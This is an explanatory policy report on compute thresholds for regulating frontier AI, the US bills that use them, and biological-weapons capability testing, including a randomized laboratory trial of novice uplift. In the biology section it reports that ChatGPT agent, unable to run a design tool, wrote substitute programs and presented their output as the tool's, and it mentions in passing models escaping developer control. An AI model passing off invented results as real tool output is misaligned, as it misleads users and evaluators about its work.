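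Another estimate comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score. Adjusted for better hardware, it is a 3.22-fold gain a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It is less relevant to a training threshold because it measures the efficiency of inference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. It finds that the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

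Tadepalli also separates out the gains that did not depend on the size of the training run, which came to only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. The table applies the training estimates to the same 10^26 example.

| Estimate | Gain per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, gains independent of scale | 1.09× | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli, pre-training, slow end of the interval | 1.8× | 1.7 × 10^25 |
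| Tadepalli, pre-training, central estimate | 2.7× | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli, pre-training, fast end of the interval | 6.3× | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The top row is so different because most of the measured gains were larger in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of 7.9-fold at around 10^15 operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field over a decade. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer that language models use now.

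Developers have already made that move, so the historical average may overstate how quickly pre-training will improve, especially for developers with small budgets. But the pre-training estimate ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning training. A fixed compute threshold will almost certainly become less effective over time. Based on the pre-training interval alone, the compute required could fall tenfold in anywhere from 15 months to four years.

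### Distillation and specialised biology models

Epoch AI cites an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation is becoming standard practice at the leading companies because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, used a larger model, Behemoth, to train its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models.

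A distilled model depends on compute used for three things: training it, training the larger model, and generating training data with the larger model. Rules usually count only the first. Also counting the larger model's training would put every small model distilled from a frontier model above the threshold, including harmless ones. Counting the compute used to generate the data is more reasonable, but it still doesn't measure how much the small model learned from that data. Microsoft used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write training text for phi-4, and this took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. That share reflects how much text GPT-4o wrote, but the benefit to phi-4 also depended on the text's quality.

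Specialised biology models often need less compute than language models. The revoked US executive order gave models trained on biological sequences a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general one. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reports that xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded this threshold sixfold and that many other models were within a factor of ten of it. These models did not appear much riskier than earlier ones. She also points out that some models with biological abilities would not count as biological models under the order. The separate threshold could therefore produce both false positives and false negatives, and a regulator that wanted one for every field would have to set and revise many thresholds.

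### Hooker's critique

Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote the essay, argues that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Part of her evidence is the progress of small models. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons somewhat overstate her case, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, and a developer can train a small model on far more text than a large one.

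Hooker's argument about prediction is more convincing. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would be easier to justify if dangerous abilities tended to appear around that point, but no government had shown that they do. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has grown fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but some other abilities have changed erratically. She also complained that the rules didn't specify which operations to count, a gap that the European Commission's guidelines have since largely filled.

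Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, adds that thresholds may encourage developers to game the compute count instead of reducing risk. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in what regulators scrutinize. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, similarly argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. The extra incentive is probably modest, since using less compute already saves them money.

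Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for specific risks. She compares this to the EU's poverty threshold, which is 60 per cent of median income and rises as incomes do.

### What each repair would fix

Heim and Koessler see capability thresholds and compute thresholds as complementary, so they call the debate over which is better "misguided". Defenders of compute thresholds have suggested several ways to fix them.

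Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold, as the EU already does, or even the compute used for inference. Counting reinforcement learning would have made little difference for a model like o1, because it would have added only about 10 per cent to the total. It will matter more as reasoning training takes up a larger share of the total. A regulator could give reinforcement learning compute extra weight, but Epoch AI says that researchers still poorly understand how much each use of compute contributes to capability.

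Inference compute is harder to include because it depends on how people use the model, which the developer can't know in advance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers keeping a threshold of 10^26 for pre-training and adding a lower one. The lower threshold would need a further condition, such as heavy use of inference, or it would make the higher one redundant. But then whether the rules cover a model could vary from customer to customer.

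Lowering the threshold would cover models like DeepSeek-V3, but also many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the present threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26. That would cover fewer models but leave DeepSeek-V3 a factor of 30 below the threshold. No single threshold can track both the frontier, where training compute is rising, and a particular dangerous capability, which needs less compute every year.

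A percentile rule like Hooker's would keep the workload manageable, and it could have caught DeepSeek-V3 if the index gave enough weight to benchmark results. But a dangerous model drops out of the top 5 per cent once enough better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Heim and Koessler favour research on effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since a base year. This corrects for erosion, but only as accurately as the efficiency gain can be measured. Using the pre-training interval above, a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP three years after the base year could count as anything from 1.9 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^26. Effective compute also leaves out inference and, unless the rules add it, the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher.

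The more modest reply is to keep the compute threshold as a first filter and restrict models only on the basis of tests. Transformer argues that testing every new model instead would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on models that predictably pose no risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well.

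A filter still misses dangerous models below the compute threshold, though, and better reasoning training, efficiency and distillation mainly add to these false negatives. Some draft laws also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", but it closes more of the gaps than any other fix, because it would cover distilled models and DeepSeek-V3 however little compute they used. Applying it requires testing models below the threshold. Cheap public benchmarks could provide a first check for general models, but a specialised biology model would need its own test.

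How much this matters for compute thresholds depends on where dangerous abilities first appear. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep emerging in the models trained with the most compute. If so, a threshold near the frontier will usually cover the first model with a new ability, and DeepSeek-V3 is a weak counterexample because it came out months after GPT-4o. GPT-5 is a stronger one because it was more capable than a model trained with more compute. However, a threshold would have covered that model and missed GPT-5 only if it fell between their training compute levels.

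### Governing models in use

Other proposals would supervise models when people use them. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but it is less certain that this technology is reliable enough for regulation. The favourable ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have low or medium skill, and none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. A cloud company can get to know the few customers who rent large numbers of chips for months, but inference involves a mass of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy.

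Most of these measures also need a company to apply them, so they don't cover downloaded models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer are close behind. Testing the first large model with a dangerous ability can therefore warn governments what small open models will soon be able to do. Governments would have less than a year to prepare, and the small models that follow may use too little training compute for testing to be required.

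## California's vetoed bill and the rules that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because it selected models by their cost and training compute rather than the danger they posed. California, New York and Illinois have since passed other laws on frontier AI, and several bills have been introduced in Congress. Most of these laws and bills still start from a compute threshold, though they usually add a test of the developer's size.

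### What SB 1047 would have covered

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would also have covered versions of those models that another company had modified at a cost of $10 million or more. The think tank CSIS's comparison of state and foreign laws, *Toward a Federal Framework*, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to the 2023 executive order, which used the same 10^26 figure.

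West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended its spending tests because they would exempt most smaller start-ups. The spending tests would have protected start-ups for longer than the compute test alone. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 by late 2026. A model had to meet both tests to be covered, so the effective threshold would have doubled without any amendment. Because training methods are also improving, the bill would have missed more dangerous models each year.

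An early version of the bill covered models above 10^26 operations and other models that one could reasonably expect to perform about as well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators. Legislators later dropped the second clause, the only part of the definition that depended on capability, and added the cost test.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before training began. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the safeguards as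 mostly a matter of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. His summary understates the shutdown requirement, but the bill did leave much of the content to the developer.

Because these duties began before training, a test of the finished model would have come too late to trigger them.

### Newsom's objection and its weak point

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) contrasted a threshold based on cost and computation with an evaluation of a system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that rules that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

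Governor Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the protein model ESM3 with about a hundredth. But this is a reason to cover smaller models too, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well.

The complaint about use makes good sense for some harms, since a model sorting hospital patients can do damage that it could not do drafting emails. It makes less sense for catastrophic misuse. A company may sell a model for drafting emails, but a customer can still ask it for help with a pathogen, and a thief who copies the weights can put it to any use. The danger of such misuse depends mainly on what the model can do and who can get access to it.

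Judging each use separately also requires knowing what the underlying model can do. Thousands of businesses may build products on one general-purpose model, and few of them could test it for weapons knowledge. The developer is better placed to run those tests but may not do so unless a law requires it. In his message, Newsom didn't explain which developers a law should cover. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing, and to state studies of threats to critical infrastructure. Such work can show developers how to assess a model, but it doesn't require them to do so.

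A state that wants evidence of actual risk could require every developer to test every model, which would burden start-ups far more than SB 1047. It could wait for a model to cause harm, which Newsom himself rejected. Otherwise, it needs an easy way to decide who must test, and SB 1047 used compute and cost figures for that purpose. Newsom's argument works better against using those figures to decide how dangerous a model is.

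### SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois

When Newsom announced the veto, he promised that several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, would analyze leading models' capabilities and risks. This effort became the California working group, which advised in 2025 against using compute thresholds alone. Later that year, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that trains a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) above this threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,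 or more than $1 billion in damage. Each year, a state department must review the definitions of covered models and developers and recommend changes to the legislature.

Most of Newsom's criticisms of SB 1047's coverage also apply to SB 53, which misses small specialised models and takes no account of where customers use large ones. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers above the threshold. SB 53 does not require developers to build in a shutdown capability before training, and its central duty is to publish a plan and follow it. If the law covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice that crude proxies should trigger light duties, and it suggests that the weight of SB 1047's duties troubled Newsom at least as much as its threshold did.

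SB 53 also lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A large developer has to explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, but the law sets no minimum standard for that decision. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and respond differently, and both would comply as long as they followed their own frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadlines vary with the severity of the incident, according to CSIS. Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who wants one federal law to replace all three state laws, calls them "closely related".

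### Regulating the company instead of the model

The revenue test in SB 53 reflects the idea that rules on frontier AI should apply to companies based on their size or spending, rather than to individual models based on their compute. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in 2025.

A company can train a more capable model with less compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. A test of yearly research spending would have covered OpenAI throughout. It would also count spending on experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data without anyone having to decide which operations belong to which model. A company would know months ahead whether the rules apply, and it wouldn't have to repeat the calculation after every round of fine-tuning.

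Another reason is that some of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Thieves can steal weights from a company with poor security, and a model can escape its developer's control before any customer uses it. A rule that applies only once a company releases a model doesn't address either risk.

Company-based rules could miss a small firm that builds a dangerous system. DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost was about 5.5 million dollars, and a specialised biology laboratory might spend less. A test that counts all research spending would cover some firms with seemingly low-cost final training runs, but not a small laboratory that starts from someone else's published model. Defenders of company-based rules can reply that new abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. If smaller developers catch up within a year, as Epoch AI expects for models that run on a personal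 computer, the rules provide early warning of those abilities but do not regulate the later models.

Combining the tests makes this problem worse if the law applies only to developers that meet all of them. Each added condition spares some harmless companies but may also exempt a dangerous one. SB 53 partly avoids this by imposing a smaller set of duties on companies that meet only the compute test.

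### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would require developers of models above the threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them.

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is more elaborate. The text as introduced, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), ties duties to compute, revenue and AI spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the one below. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

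| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Shutdown capability and safety protocol before training; annual audits; incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 53, basic duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | Reports on models and safety incidents |
| SB 53, large developers | The same, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published risk framework |
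| RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published risk framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | Reports on models and safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published risk framework; annual independent audit; registration |
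| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Capability matters only once a developer falls under the bill. A large developer must then set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test its models against them and use the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The outside organisation then judges whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The government would license the organisations and could revoke a licence if new technology made an organisation's methods obsolete.

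Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with larger expected benefits may carry a larger risk of mass death. The risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe instead cap the probability of harm. The bill's standard also requires an estimate of the benefits, and the developer will know the most about them and have the strongest reason to exaggerate them.

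The drafters chose a good baseline for deciding whether a model creates a catastrophic risk. An assessor ignores information from the model if it is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's foundation model gives it too. This makes it much harder for small increases in risk to add up unnoticed.

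The compute threshold is less well designed. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department may raise it but not lower it, even though the official must take account of better algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower it. Lowering it would require Congress to pass an amendment. The bill also covers only foundation models, so it would exclude a specialised biology model however much compute its developer used. The small, specialised model in Newsom's example would therefore meet neither the compute threshold nor the foundation-model requirement.

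It is also unclear how the threshold applies to small companies. The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model already above the threshold might therefore count as a frontier developer after spending very little. The European Commission avoided this by counting only modifications that use at least a third of the original compute. The American bill leaves regulators to define a substantial modification, so they may solve the problem later.

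For emergencies, the bill uses a direct judgement of risk. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. The power covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, but it doesn't cover models below that threshold, even if they are more dangerous.

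### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a lower compute threshold combined with a test of the company's AI revenue or spending. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, recommends covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic acknowledges that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

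A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI will usually have trained a model above 10^25 operations already, so the company test largely determines who is covered. The low compute threshold still helps keep a large company under the rules if it moves to smaller training runs.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the bill puts the framework's ideas into legal form. Developers would test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators would review the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's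 control.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or a common standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic had the same worry in June, when it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign some of them to developers at random. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

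The two proposals also differ in how they handle doubtful evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model, and the judge would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. A court might reasonably hesitate when experts dispute whether a laboratory test predicts a real attack. Meanwhile, a developer could publish the weights, and no later order would get them back. The risk under the FRONTIER Act is that an official with weak evidence or a political motive shuts down a useful model for weeks.

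Although Bullock criticized the proposal, he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

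### The dispute over 10^25 operations

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft as too broad. In a 17 October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

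He returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include risk assessments before training and safety thresholds that a company must meet before developing its models further. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He argued that the rules would cost smaller developers relatively more and so favour the companies that could most easily afford them.

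The arithmetic is right, and the argument about costs is sound in principle. Weeks of specialist testing cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that testing, audits and reports cost $5 million a year, which is 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 25% of a $20 million one. At the prices Heim and Koessler reported, a training run of 10^25 operations now costs about $3.5 million in chip time, so compliance could cost more than training the model.

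Whether start-ups would have to pay that cost depends on the company test. If Anthropic's legislation keeps the test in its framework, a firm with $50 million in AI revenue and a $20 million research budget would be exempt no matter how much compute it uses. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the European threshold, which is also 10^25 operations but has no such exemption. The FRONTIER Act has a higher compute threshold, but its lowest tier ignores revenue, so it would give a well-funded start-up some duties that Anthropic's framework would not.

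His "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because more companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the market grows, and Anthropic would adjust that figure only for inflation unless a regulator changed it. The framework does call for a review of the criteria at least once a year, which gives the regulator a chance to respond.

Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would do little for start-ups that the company test already exempts. It would mainly exempt large companies' smaller models, including distilled models and models that get much of their ability from reasoning training. The difficult case for Anthropic is a start-up that falls below the revenue and spending thresholds and builds a dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that model only if the start-up had to test for the capability, and Sacks wants to spare start-ups the cost of such testing, among other costs.

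## Biological-weapons tests and the laboratory trial that checked them

The effectiveness of a law that makes developers test for dangerous abilities depends on the quality of the tests. Researchers have checked most directly in biology whether test results carry over to the real world. In 2025 AI models outscored expert virologists on questions about laboratory work, and Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In a later randomized trial, novices who used similar models in a real laboratory completed the main set of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

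### From exam questions to the laboratory

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to plan the attack, get hold of materials, do difficult laboratory work and release the pathogen without getting caught. Each kind of test covers only some of these steps.

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run. OpenAI has a set, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, that covers every stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to release. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, scored above 20 per cent at each stage. This shows that the model can gather sensitive information and state some of it correctly. It doesn't measure uplift, because the user may be unable to act on the answer. A model that browses may also find an answer online instead of working it out, which OpenAI counts as contamination of the test. How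 the model got the answer hardly matters to an attacker, unless they could have found the page just as easily themselves.

Troubleshooting questions come closer to laboratory practice because they describe an experiment that went wrong and ask how to fix it, which people usually learn by doing experiments. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it has 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 expert virologists. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions matched to their fields.

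AI Frontiers warns that such systems could turn amateurs into capable attackers. But a virologist who scores 22 per cent can still run experiments, so the test must miss much of what makes virologists capable. The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material, so they are only a proxy for dangerous work. Scores published under the test's name don't always cover the same questions, either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model, gives a total of 279 questions but covers only the 107 that need no images.

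Whether a model counts as "expert-level" depends heavily on the test and the experts. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, every model that OpenAI compared with ChatGPT agent beat the average human score of 40 per cent, including the 2024 model GPT-4o. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, where models had to write their own answers, all of them fell below 42 per cent, the median score of 19 PhD scientists. On a third set, about unwritten know-how, every model beat a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, but none matched the experts' consensus answers.

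Supervised uplift studies compare how well people do a task, such as writing a plan, with and without a model. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes trials of this kind that the company ran on acquiring biological weapons. These studies can show that a model improves a plan on paper, but they don't show whether the plan would work or whether the person could carry it out.

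OpenAI instead asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each using a version of ChatGPT agent without its usual refusals, and then judge how much it would help different users. They expected the largest gains for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that some of the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These are informed opinions, since nobody in the exercise tried the experiments.

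A trial in a physical laboratory measures whether people can do the laboratory work. It does not test whether they can find materials, set up a secret laboratory or release a pathogen, and, for safety, researchers use harmless substitutes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found few earlier studies of hands-on work, and those were very short or had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had to make their decisions in 2025 without a large trial.

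### Two precautionary ratings

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its safety policy required these safeguards for a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the policy also required them if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold.

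Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the stricter safeguards. It reported that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The classifiers are meant to block long chains of help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

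Two months later OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for that rating if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the model performed much like o3 and other earlier models. OpenAI replied that each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but earlier models had already been close to the threshold and small steps could add up to crossing it. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

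SecureBio's outside check of ChatGPT agent gave mixed results. The agent failed the 15 virology questions that o3 usually fails. On ten questions that required searching the scientific literature thoroughly, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. In another task, it could not get a design tool to run, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Midway through the testing, OpenAI's product seemed to change, so that the agent gave quick answers instead of investigating at length, and its scores on two of the tests dropped below o3's. A rating based only on those two scores would have depended on when SecureBio ran the tests.

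Both companies asked for evidence that a model is safe enough to leave unrestricted, whereas the usual approach is to ask for evidence that it is dangerous before restricting it. Their approach makes sense when the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the drawbacks of the safeguards. It also makes sense because a company can quickly switch off an unnecessary classifier but can't take back help that someone has already used.

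A "cannot rule out" standard is hard to stop applying, because once models beat the experts on a test, developers can't use that test to clear the next model either. They then have to produce more expensive evidence or keep the safeguards indefinitely. In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence. Outsiders can infer from a precautionary rating that a company is worried, but not whether its model has the dangerous ability.

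### The trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals should not have held people back much.

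The five tasks together modelled how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants made a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

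Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

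The models looked somewhat more useful on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the people with models had completed every step except the final one in assembling DNA, where models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

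Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. It estimates that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that they help at all is 85.5 per cent. For the core tasks, the estimated multiplier is 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance, but it uses far more of the laboratory results.

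The main comparison was too small for the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they actually saw, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard approximation gives the size that a better trial would need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs:

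n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

That is more than three times the number who took part, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### Why the trial does not settle the ratings

Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could not rule out serious help to a novice. The trial's results don't rule it out either, at least if "serious" could mean doubling someone's chances. Neither company had put a number on "significantly" or "meaningfully", so nobody can say whether an uplift of 1.42 would have crossed their thresholds. The missing number would have mattered less if the trial had found a tenfold gain or a tight estimate around zero.

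*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also makes a significant difference in a study of operational planning. It estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. At the upper end of the trial's interval, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, a gain of slightly more than 10 points. The trial's tasks were easier than making influenza, so the comparison is loose. Still, because the trial can't exclude a gain of that size, it doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

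The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. OpenAI's specialists thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice, and a trial with 77 people per group is too small to show much about the most determined one in a thousand. But participants also had a stocked laboratory, legal materials and pay for their time, none of which a terrorist would have by default. The trial did not measure whether models help people get them.

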